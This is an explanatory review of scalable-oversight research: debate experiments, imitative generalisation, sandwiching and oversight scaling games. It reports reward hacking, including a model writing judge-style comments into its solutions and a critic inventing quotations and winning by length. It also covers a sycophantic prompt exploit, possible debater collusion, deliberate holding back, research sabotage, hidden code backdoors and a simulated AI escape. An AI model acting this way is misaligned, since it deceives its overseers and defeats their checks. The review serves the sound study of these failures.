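A simpler prompt halved the gain in the first row, to 7.3 points. The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater doesn't explain which pairs benefited. Qwen3-4B was further behind its debater than Qwen3.5-35B was, but gained nothing from the debates. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge actually checked the critic's objections. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was about as good as the judge at this, and the judge did much less of its own checking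 once a critic had spoken, instead summarising the criticism as if it were a witness's testimony. The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Where debate worked, it mostly reduced how often judges approved wrong solutions. That rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A drop of that size would reverse the outcome in the earlier worked example, provided the errors don't change in response.

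Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and the later rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. These experiments therefore support asking for a second opinion more than they support the long exchanges the theory describes.

### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on subjects where they were likely to start with mistaken beliefs. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as "mirror life", with ten questions on each. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

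Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, so debate corrected more mistaken beliefs than it created. A conversation with a single consultant made little difference, with accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Accuracy after debate was still low, since guessing would give 50%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, which puts the 95% interval for the 57.6% figure at roughly 47% to 68%. The debates may therefore have only offset the judges' misconceptions, leaving them no more accurate than chance.

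The same debates helped models less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

A jury might protect against systematic mistakes like the one about 91, provided its members don't all make the same one. Voudouris and colleagues argued this on theoretical grounds in 2026, and Carro and colleagues found some support for it. In their study, a weighted vote among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result they reported. Juries of language models showed no significant improvement, even when they were larger. When juries of similar models discussed the case, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

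### Training models to debate

All these debaters were already trained models following instructions. Irving and colleagues wanted to use the judge's verdicts as training rewards, which is a much harder test of the judge because the debaters can learn its weaknesses.

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on QuALITY by having them debate copies of themselves, and found that judges became more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a capable model, of the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, on difficult competition mathematics. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human rater with a model. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training.

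In the baseline, the model wrote a solution, the judge decided whether the final answer was correct, and the judge's approval was the reward. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote up to 150 words against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and each role's reward was its share of the votes. If six votes went to the solution, its author received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training never used the correct answers, but the researchers had them and could use them to measure the results.

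As the earlier worked example predicts, the baseline's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to write comments in its solutions as if it were the judge, declaring the answer right. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

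With a critic, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same, and the model held its peak accuracy for much longer. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more useful than the two extra points, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. Some of that stability may come from slower training, since they cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems.

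They also weakened the judge by limiting it to fewer than fifty words and turning off its private reasoning. The judge then stayed reliable only when the author had a further turn to answer the critic. This is better evidence for the theory than the results of Elasky and colleagues, because the extra round helped here. The arguments were not encouraging, since the critic invented quotations and accused the author of misreading the question, and the author replied in capital letters.

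The word limit was essential. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge was impressed by length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training with current models will by default produce a critic that exploits the judge, unless developers restrict what the critic can do. Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time with easier problems. Their model both solved more problems and had a critic that learned to win with spurious objections.

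A limit of 150 words stops some tricks but also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In another test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic only for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly. The same model learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well when trained separately, so its difficulty was in convincing the judge. Convincing a judge will presumably be harder for a safety report than in mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake.

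### A thousand steps and one mistake

An honest debater would sometimes lose even with a perfect judge. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this problem in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), after work on practice debates between people.

Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two large primes. To support her claim, she splits the whole numbers from 2 up to the number's square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that each interval contains no divisor. Exactly 999 of these claims are true. Bob knows that her conclusion is false, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But neither he nor Alice can tell which interval contains the factor. Much of modern encryption relies on such factors being too hard to find.

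Bob has to challenge one of the 1,000 steps. If he picks at random, he will attack a true claim 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge will see him fail. In the prime-counting debate he could always find the false half because he knew the true counts. Here, with very little effort, Alice has made an argument whose flaw is hidden from everyone, including her.

A rule against arguments with 1,000 steps would reject true conclusions along with false ones. If the number were prime, an honest Alice could give the same argument and Bob would again be unable to name a false step, so the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

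In this example Bob can get around the problem by showing the judge the quick test, but in other subjects he may have no such test. A model might recognise from many past examples that a plan will fail without having any argument a person could follow. Its opponent could then respond with a long, plausible argument in which each step is almost certainly true.

### Betting on the steps

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras changed the game so that Bob doesn't need to find the flaw. Alice is now the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*:

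1. The prover breaks the claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each one is true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach one that the judge can check.

The prover does well only by finding a probability that is wrong. In the factoring example, Bob can say that each of the 1,000 intervals is 99.9% likely to be free of divisors. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't pick an interval for which 99.9% is badly wrong, and this ignorance now puts her at as much of a disadvantage as it does him.

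To get from these probabilities to a verdict on the original claim, the method needs a *stability* condition: small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion much. Alice's argument fails this test. It needs all 1,000 steps to be true, so small doubts multiply, as they did for the report in ten parts. If the steps are independent and each is 99.99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are is 90%. At 99.9% it is 37%, and at 99.5% it is below 1%. Nobody in the debate could show that one of these figures is better than another, so the argument cannot settle the claim. A conclusion that needs only more than half of 1,000 observations to be sound can be stable. If the estimator gives each observation about an 80% chance of being sound, changing that to 79% or 81% makes no difference to the verdict.

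Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under their stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as a dishonest one needs. A dishonest debater therefore can't win by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. However, some true claims may have no stable argument, and an honest debater can't establish those claims with this method.

It is unclear how many useful questions would remain. A single mistake can invalidate a mathematical proof or make a program insecure, so the natural arguments for both are unstable. Safety reports seem more promising because they often combine different kinds of evidence, but if a shared assumption connects the probabilities, as with the ten papers, a small change in one number changes the whole conclusion. The theorem also proves only that a winning honest strategy exists, not that training would find it or that real judges would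 be accurate enough at the bottom of the argument. None of the experiments described above used this form of debate, and their judges were often misled by tricks much simpler than obfuscation, such as length and capital letters.

### What a safety case would need besides debate

Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. It has four main claims:

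1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
3. It does not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim needs what Hilton and colleagues call exploration guarantees. Reinforcement learning can reward only behaviour that a model tries, so a model that never tries the best honest arguments, perhaps because it is deliberately holding back, won't learn to make them. The second claim needs good human input, since every debate ends with a person's verdict, and a solution to obfuscated arguments. To support the third, the developer would keep training the agent by debate while it is in use.

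The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. A research agent that gets one experiment in fifty wrong may be tolerable if other experiments would expose the mistake, but a mistaken decision to release a dangerous system would not be tolerable. The sketch therefore applies better to much of the work that goes into a safety report than to the report's final conclusion.

The experiments so far mainly test the second claim. Elasky and colleagues describe their work as a test of one narrow prerequisite, whether debate helps a weak judge reach more accurate verdicts. The results of Kenton and colleagues also provide a little evidence on the first claim, but it is mixed because their critic stopped improving early in training.

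### Yudkowsky and Irving

At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, Geoffrey Irving defended scalable oversight in a 90-minute exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone. Irving had worked at several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute, and was by then chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. The LessWrong user gustaf (2026) transcribed the exchange and published it in November as *Transcript*.

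Yudkowsky and Irving each began by naming beliefs they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or any close to them, cannot align systems far more capable than people. Irving raised his hand high to show strong disagreement. That disagreement affects how each would read the results above. If the problem is only moderately hard, a method that keeps a judge reliable for longer is a useful gain, and developers can fix the remaining weaknesses as they find them. Yudkowsky doesn't expect developers to fix those weaknesses in time.

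In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that a system trained on human feedback learns the raters' systematic errors. He also argued that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other well enough to coordinate. Two debaters might then both do better by misleading the judge than by exposing each other, whatever the rules reward.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues accepted that people tend to believe arguments for what they already think, and that debate would fail if judges were bad enough. But they expected that above some level of judge reliability, only the debaters' ability would matter. They suggested several ways to help people reach that level, including majority votes, training, choosing better judges, and identifying the questions that people can't judge even with a debate. A zero-sum reward also discourages the debaters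 from coordinating, because it gives each one a reason to expose the other in every round of training.

There is little evidence on coordination. Kenton and colleagues told their debaters to mislead the judge, but training overrode the instruction, and the model went back to solving the problems correctly because that was the easier way to win. The author and critic were also the same model, which should make coordination easiest. But an instruction in a prompt is much weaker than a goal the model has acquired for itself, and Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild.

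## Teaching people what the model learned so that they can label the hard cases

A debate is hard to judge when the evidence for a claim is spread over thousands of past cases. Beth Barnes gave an example on the podcast AXRP (2021) in which two models disagree about how to solve a physics problem. One claims that using conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than adding up the forces, and the other claims the opposite. Each bases its claim only on the many problems it has tried. The judge would have to go through all those problems to settle the dispute, and do so again for each similar dispute.

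Paul Christiano proposed a way around this in 2020, which he called *learning the prior*. A computer goes through the data once and produces a set of notes, called z, that people can use to judge new cases. Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), and the method now has both names.

Normally a network learns from D, the examples people can judge reliably, and developers hope it will do well on D*, the examples people can't judge reliably. In Christiano's proposal, people themselves apply what was learned from D to D*. For forecasts of the next decade, the text z might be a few pages of methods for extending trends, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities.

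### Searching for the notes

Ideally, a person would study all of D, learn everything it can teach, and then label D*. Barnes accepts that developers don't need the method when people can do this, or when somebody has already written a good guide. It is for cases where D is too large, or its patterns are too complicated to pick up from a few examples. The computer then looks for the notes with the highest score:

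score(z) = log P(z) + sum over D of log P(y | x, z)

Here x is an example in D and y is its known label. P(z) is the person's *prior* for the notes, which is how likely the person thinks they are to be true before seeing any of D. P(y | x, z) is the probability the person gives to the known label after looking at x and taking the notes as true. The notes with the highest score are z*.

By Bayes' rule, z* is the set of notes that the person would consider most probable after reading all of D, provided the labels are independent given the notes. Barnes told AXRP that z isn't meant to be a single best guess about the world. The notes can express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range for a quantity. *Notes on Learning the Prior* expresses doubt that the procedure, as described so far, could produce anything except a single best guess.

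With a million examples and a thousand candidate sets of notes, the formula needs a billion human judgements. Barnes's version therefore uses models that imitate people:

1. Ask people how plausible some candidate notes are, and how they would label some examples if the notes were true.
2. Train one model to predict the plausibility judgements and another to predict the labelling judgements.
3. Use these models to search for notes with a high score. As the notes change, collect new judgements and retrain.
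4. Give z* to people and have them label a random sample of D*.
5. Train a final model on those labels and run it on the rest of D*.

People find it hard to assign a probability to a set of notes, so in practice they would compare two sets and pick the more plausible one, much as raters compare outputs to train a reward model.

In Christiano's method, notes get a good score only if people who rely on them label D correctly. A developer could more simply ask a model to explain its predictions and penalise explanations that sound suspicious, but the explanations might have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

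### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in D is standing on snow, but some in D* are on grass.

An ordinary network trained on D might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. It might also learn that a picture with many white pixels in the bottom half is a husky. Both rules work on D, and nothing in the network's design strongly favours the sensible one. A person who saw both rules written down would immediately prefer the one about the dog, even if they had never heard of huskies.

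Suppose D has 100 photographs. The breed note describes the dog, and the snow note describes the background. Snow is easy to spot, so the snow note fits D slightly better. With invented numbers and natural logarithms:

| | Breed note | Snow note |
|---|---|---|
| Person's prior | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Log of the prior | −4.6 | −9.2 |
| Probability given to each known label | 96% | 98% |
| Sum of logs over 100 photographs | −4.1 | −2.0 |
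| Score | −8.7 | −11.2 |

The breed note scores 2.5 points higher than the snow note, which makes it about 13 times as probable. People then use the breed note to label a sample of D*, and they recognise huskies on grass.

But the prior counts only once, while every photograph adds to the advantage of the note that fits better. With 224 or more photographs, the snow note has the higher score, and with 1,000 it leads by 16 points. The person's common sense therefore decides between the notes only when they fit D about equally well or when D is small.

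A better note could solve this by describing the breed and adding that the huskies in D happened to be photographed in winter. It could fit D as well as the snow note does, and if the person gave it a prior of 1 in 1,000, it would beat the snow note however many photographs there were. It would also let the reader recognise a husky on grass. So the method works only if the search finds a sensible explanation for every pattern in D that a silly rule could use, including any systematic mistakes by the people who labelled D.

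### Why the last step is ordinary training

In the earlier example of long and short programs, no test on D could distinguish a network that had learned the truth from one that had learned people's verdicts. With z*, developers have labels from D* itself. They can pick examples at random, train on some and test on the others, and the test results should apply to the rest of D*. If they doubt an answer, they can give the example and the notes to a person and compare the two answers.

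The final model is therefore a human simulator by design, but it simulates a person who has learned what there is to learn from D. In the vault example, if people had learned from the notes how to recognise a tampered camera, the simulator would report the theft.

The test on D* measures only how well the model agrees with people who use the notes. If the notes are wrong about D*, the model can pass the test perfectly and still be wrong. The test can also miss rare failures. If a model gives a disastrous answer once in a million cases, a test on 2,000 examples has only a 0.2% chance of including one. *Notes on Learning the Prior* cites a related objection from the researcher Rohin Shah that a model trained to imitate people's answers could have a goal of its own, such as gaining power, and imitate them only while that was useful.

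People's priors can also be wrong. A physicist in 1880 would have found notes that relied on the luminiferous aether very plausible, and would have found notes in which moving clocks run slow absurd. Enough evidence in D would overcome these priors, but where D has no evidence on the question, the notes and the labels for D* would reflect them.

### Notes that nobody has time to read

A few pages of text can't hold everything a large network learns from millions of examples. Barnes considers two larger forms for z: a very long text and an annotated neural network.

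People would need amplification or debate to use a text the size of a library. In a debate, two models could argue about how to label a photograph, assuming that everything in the library is true, and quote the passages that support their answers. The judge would read only those passages. For a photograph of a husky, they might include a page about wolf-like dogs. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to answering each question after a few hours with Wikipedia. The answers could be much better than the person's unaided ones and would still rest on human judgement.

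This would also settle the dispute about energy and forces, since the debaters could look up in the notes when each approach works. But it adds the weaknesses of debate. A judge misled by an argument's length or a hidden flaw will be misled about what the library implies.

Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. Pictures usually teach people to recognise a breed better than a description does, and Barnes finds it much less clear how anyone could write useful instructions about protein folding. She gives the example of a blind person labelling photographs. Text instructions would have to explain how to find the edges of objects using calculations on each pixel. The person would do much better with a network that already had detectors for fur, ears and tails, each with a note explaining what it detects.

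In this version, the search adjusts the network and its annotations together. An annotation might state that neuron 327 responds to dog ears. If the neuron responds to boats instead, people who trust the annotation will mislabel dogs and the score will fall. An annotation that calls a snow detector a "husky detector" would not lower the score on D, but a person could see that nothing about fur, ears or a tail feeds into the detector, and give the annotation a low prior.

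This makes the method similar to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside networks. Chris Olah, a leading researcher in that field, has proposed *microscope AI*, in which researchers would train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Imitative generalisation would skip the extraction and search directly for a form of the knowledge that people can understand. Both methods depend on the knowledge having such a form.

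The notes could also consist of a single instruction to copy whatever a certain large network answers. People who followed it would label D almost perfectly, but the developer would again be trusting an unexplained network on D*. Barnes said on AXRP that people's priors have to count against such notes heavily enough that a readable alternative scores higher whenever one exists.

This requires a very strong prior. Suppose the network gives each known label a probability of 99.9%, and people with readable notes give it 98%. Over a million examples, the network scores about 19,200 points more. To offset this, a person would have to consider the instruction to copy the network more than 10^8,000 times less likely than the readable notes. A careful calculation might justify a figure like that, because a network with billions of adjustable numbers is one of a vast number of possibilities, but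 nobody has an intuitive sense of how implausible that is. Unless people have help with the calculation, the readable notes have to be very nearly as accurate as the network.

### How plausible is a whole library?

People can use a library one passage at a time, but the formula also needs P(z), the probability that the whole library is true. Geoffrey Irving raised this problem in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), which includes his discussion of it with Shah and comments from Evan Hubinger.

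Irving imagines notes with four versions of the same statement, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a big, fluffy dog that's very similar to a wolf", and a fifth statement that tomatoes are usually red. The four husky statements are nearly certain to be true or false together, so if each statement is 90% likely to be true, the probability that all four are true is still about 90%. Adding the tomato statement lowers the probability to about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Someone who treated all five as independent would get 0.9⁵, or 59%. With a thousand versions of the husky statement alone, the same mistake would give a probability of less than one in 10⁴⁵ instead of roughly 90%.

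Sorting the statements into groups wouldn't fully solve this, because a network can generate a long series of sentences whose topic changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes, with no obvious place to divide the series.

Shah suggested using a debate. Say Alice claims that the whole text has probability 10⁻³⁰. She splits this into 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half if the first is true. Bob accepts the first figure but thinks the second should be 10⁻¹¹, so they split the second half, and keep splitting until their disagreement is about a single sentence. The judge then has to decide how likely that sentence is, given the rest of the text.

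Irving replied that the judge can't read the rest of the text. The debate works if only one or two other sentences matter, but nobody has shown that this is generally true. Checking sentences two at a time can miss a contradiction among three. *Notes on Learning the Prior* gives the example of a four-sided die and three claims about a roll, "it was 1 or 2", "it was 1 or 3" and "it was 2 or 3". Any two are true together a quarter of the time, but all three can't be true at once. A dishonest debater could cite the probabilities for pairs as evidence for a text that contradicts itself.

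Irving still hoped that a workable approximation might exist. People manage in everyday life by basing an argument on a few statements whose connections they can follow. He suggested that developers could find out how this goes wrong and leave a margin of safety by declining to answer questions the approximation can't handle. Shah worried that a capable enough model would eventually find deceptive arguments that exploited the gap. Irving thought a large enough margin could close the gap, however intelligent the model was.

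If somebody did find a way to calculate P(z), it could catch a kind of lie that ordinary debate misses. Suppose an event has twenty possible explanations, only one of which can be true, and a model argues for each one in a separate debate, giving it a 30% chance. Each debate sounds reasonable, but the probabilities add up to 600%. Irving gives a similar example from the economist Tyler Cowen. A government stimulus might make sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if it doesn't. A model could recommend both to people who asked at different times. Hubinger suggested a simpler remedy: let a debater point out what its opponent would have answered to some other question.

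### Notes that win approval

The search also favors notes that people will find plausible, which can lead it to select notes that mislead them. In the earlier worked example, selection by human approval made persuasive errors more common.

D offers some protection, because the notes have to help people give its known labels. But it can't be used to test a sentence that matters only on D*. For example, notes for reviewing programs might contain a false claim about programs of more than 5,000 lines. If D has no programs that long, the claim doesn't affect how well the notes fit D.

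If people's priors were consistent, the search would still remove the claim, because adding a claim to a text can only make the whole text less likely to be true. Even a claim that the reader considered 90% likely would lower the score by 0.1 points and gain nothing. But people often find a detailed story more believable than a bare one. If the false claim made the notes seem more complete, people would rate them higher and the search would keep it. Barnes told AXRP she would like to see practice runs in which people try to follow instructions while something tries to persuade them not to.

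The search would also be expensive. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights by calculating which small changes would reduce its errors, but there is no equally direct way to improve a long text. Barnes suggests having people write and revise candidate notes, then training a model to imitate them. Even if this worked, a developer would have to pay for the human judgements and several models, while a competitor could just train on D and hope that the result works well.

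### What has become of the idea

Barnes described imitative generalisation as "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". About a year after proposing it, Christiano wrote that he had mostly given up on making z a huge text produced by a second model. He thought z would have to resemble the structure of the network that ordinary training produces, and Irving also considered this likely. *Notes on Learning the Prior* concludes that the method might then turn into a version of microscope AI, and leaves open whether researchers should give up on it and work on interpretability directly. Irving commented that any explanation of what a model knows would have to simplify the statistics for people. He saw two ways to make that safe. The simplification could lose little enough to stay within the safety margin, or researchers could solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge and then restrict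 the model to acting on what people understand.

The method does not appear to have had a full-scale test, in which people would use notes from such a search to label a D* whose answers the researchers have held back. Other forms of scalable oversight have been tested in at least small experiments, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

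The closest experiment is in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (updated June 2026), by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues. They left a model's weights unchanged and had a language model repeatedly rewrite the first model's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each task, to earn more reward. Whatever the process learned had to be in the prompt, where a person could read it. One commenter saw big similarities between this method and imitative generalisation, and knew of no empirical work on imitative generalisation itself.

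Biddulph and colleagues used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas, and the reward was higher for agreeing with users who had trusted AI advice in the past. The final prompt told the model to look through its memory of each user, tell the trusting ones that their suspicions were true, and correct the sceptical ones. This trick is as easy to spot as the snow rule. The researchers also trained the model's weights on the same rewards with reinforcement learning, and the resulting models described such tricks in their written reasoning less reliably than the prompts did.

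The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that exploited the reward. This reduced the cheating and generally improved performance on the real task. In a few cases, remaining instructions that looked harmless still led to some cheating. The prompts also might not reveal a trick the model already used before anyone rewrote its instructions.

The experiment differs from Christiano's proposal in that a language model rather than a person followed the notes, no person's prior guided the search, and the tasks didn't involve a move from D to D*. It still provides some evidence on whether notes can compete with ordinary training. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Showing the prompt-writer examples from the reinforcement-trained model closed part of the gap. Biddulph and colleagues expect better methods to close more of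 it, but they accept that some strategies may be hard to put into words.

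## How to test oversight when the right answer is unknown

Nobody has the correct verdicts on D*, so a developer can't find out whether debate, critics or notes help people judge D* by scoring those people's verdicts. Researchers therefore use stand-in tasks where the judge doesn't know the answer but somebody else does, or where the answer will become known later.

### Sandwiching

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) starts with the example of asking GPT-3 for health advice. GPT-3 was trained on far more text about illness than the average Reddit user has read, but it tended to respond by continuing the text as a random internet user might. Cotra wanted to know how people who understood less medicine than the model could get its best advice, and how they could tell that they had succeeded.

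She called her suggested experiment *sandwiching*, because the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people:

1. Choose a fuzzy task that the model could do better than one group of people but not better than a group of experts.
2. Train a copy of the model on the experts' examples and feedback, to see how well it can do.
3. Have the less capable group supervise another copy, without any help from the experts.
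4. Have the experts score the second copy and compare it with the first.

In one version, people who can't program supervise a coding model. In another, people who speak only English supervise a translator from French, with at most a dictionary. Cotra expected these supervisors to need some mixture of AI assistants, questions broken into smaller ones, simpler explanations from the model, and better training.

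The experts have to stay out of the third step, which is hard to ensure. If a researcher who knows medicine writes the raters' instructions, the raters get some expert knowledge indirectly. Cotra therefore wanted methods that didn't depend on the researchers' understanding of the subject.

A commenter under Cotra's post thought people had been failing at this problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but relies on a lawyer for the legal knowledge, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. An owner who was also a legal expert would usually get a better contract than the two of them produce together, even though the lawyer is trying to help.

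### Exam questions with an unreliable assistant

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version at Anthropic in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts.

One task used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used QuALITY, the story questions from the debate experiments. Participants could see the story but had only five minutes, and reading it took 15 to 30. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The assistant, a model with 52 billion parameters, was often wrong.

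| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from earlier estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The assistant added about 18 points to an individual's score on the exam questions and 28 on the stories. People with the assistant also beat the model's best score by about 10 points, so they weren't just copying its answers. With voting, the assistant closed half the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions and 83% of it on the stories, based on a calculation like the one for PGR.

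Participants found their own ways to question the model. They asked for facts and definitions before asking which option was right. Some asked whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence the next. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. A person who lacks only time can check a quotation, and the exam questions had no comparable check, which may be why the assistant helped more with the stories.

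Participants also became more confident, sometimes without good reason. The group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct. A real overseer would have had no reason to doubt the 16 or so that were wrong. Bowman and colleagues found that participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them.

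The experiment was easier than real oversight because participants saw the correct answer after each question. This showed them which strategies were working, though their scores barely improved between the first half and the second. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one participant from each task. These two had scored 84% and 89% without help, which was better than the model, so they didn't belong in the less capable group, but excluding them made it harder to notice cases where the assistant didn't help. The results in the table come from only four people per task.

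### Why success with lay people may not carry over to experts

Suppose a method lets lay people supervise medical advice as well as doctors could. A developer would like to conclude that it will also let doctors supervise a model that knows more medicine than any doctor. Cotra started by assuming that a method that had worked in several fields, without any expert knowledge built into it, would have a good chance of continuing to work. This is a reasonable first guess, but the two situations differ in important ways.

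A model can reuse the explanations in textbooks to teach lay people medicine, but no textbook covers what no doctor knows.

In a sandwiching experiment, experts score the answers, so a method passes if it leads lay people to the experts' verdict, even if that verdict is wrong. If such an experiment had been run on physics in 1880, a method that taught lay people to believe in the luminiferous aether would have scored highest, because most physicists then wrongly believed in it.

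Bowman and colleagues describe sandwiching as two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied. In the outer loop, experts score the result, and researchers revise the method and try again. The goal is a method that succeeds on the first attempt at the inner loop, because there will be no outer loop when the model's ability exceeds the experts'.

Scoring many methods and picking the best can make that method look better than it is. Suppose researchers try twenty equally good methods, each on its own 100 questions. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the top score will be about 9 points too high on average. A fresh set of questions would correct the figure, but it wouldn't show whether the method works on questions that no expert can answer, which is the same circular problem that training proxies have.

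Researchers can at least vary the gap between overseer and model and see how quickly oversight gets worse as it widens.

### Guards and Houdinis

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests oversight with games between language models. A player called the Guard tries to oversee another called the Houdini, which tries to evade that oversight. The researchers assign the roles and know the secrets, so they can tell who won without an expert, however capable the players are.

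They rated the players with the Elo system from chess:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

This is the Bradley–Terry curve again with a different scale. A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11. Every model got one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which reflect user preferences and are therefore an imperfect guide to intelligence.

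They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once it played perfectly. A simple counting game fitted this pattern. Two players take turns raising a count by 1 to 4, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who stops on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, so once a model has found that strategy, more intelligence doesn't help.

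The four games meant to resemble oversight differed a great deal:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | More capable Houdinis | More capable Guards | Oversight succeeds across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the killer among them by discussion and votes | Do better | Improve faster than Houdinis | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the true side | Do no better | Do better | 51.7% |
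| Backdoor Code | Spot a malicious change hidden in a program | Do much better | Do slightly better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | Do hardly any better | Do better | 9.4% |

A gap of 400 points on Chatbot Arena means users would prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven. A judge who tossed a coin would win half the time in debate, so the debate figure is less impressive than it looks. In all four games, success generally fell as the gap grew.

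The last column assumes that developers bridge the gap in the number of steps that gives the highest chance of success. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes trusted and oversees the next. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and both skills rise point for point with general ability. Against a Houdini that is 1,200 points more capable, the Guard is 800 points behind and wins about 1% of the time. If developers take six steps of 200 points, each Guard is 200 points ahead and wins 76% of the time. All six have to win, so the chance of success is 0.76⁶, or 19%, which is the highest that any number of steps can give here. Without the initial advantage, extra steps would lower the chance.

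It would be wrong to read these percentages as forecasts.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the fitted lines continue beyond the models in the experiment. In the backdoor game, more capable Houdinis did better because their backdoors worked more often, not because they were better at hiding working ones. That advantage might disappear once every model could write a working backdoor. In the wargame, another model told the story and decided whether the AI had escaped, so the results partly depend on which events that model treated as plausible. The differences between games are more useful than the percentages, since they suggest choosing forms of oversight in which the overseer gains more from extra ability than the system it oversees does.

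### Experts who can only rule an answer out

Games avoid the need for experts, but a developer may also want to score a model on real questions that no single expert can answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes using specialists' partial knowledge. For example, a cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still be sure that the problem isn't the heart.

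Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The developer picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in that specialist's field. A "yes" identifies the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one wrong answer. Because the specialist is chosen at random, each wrong answer is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

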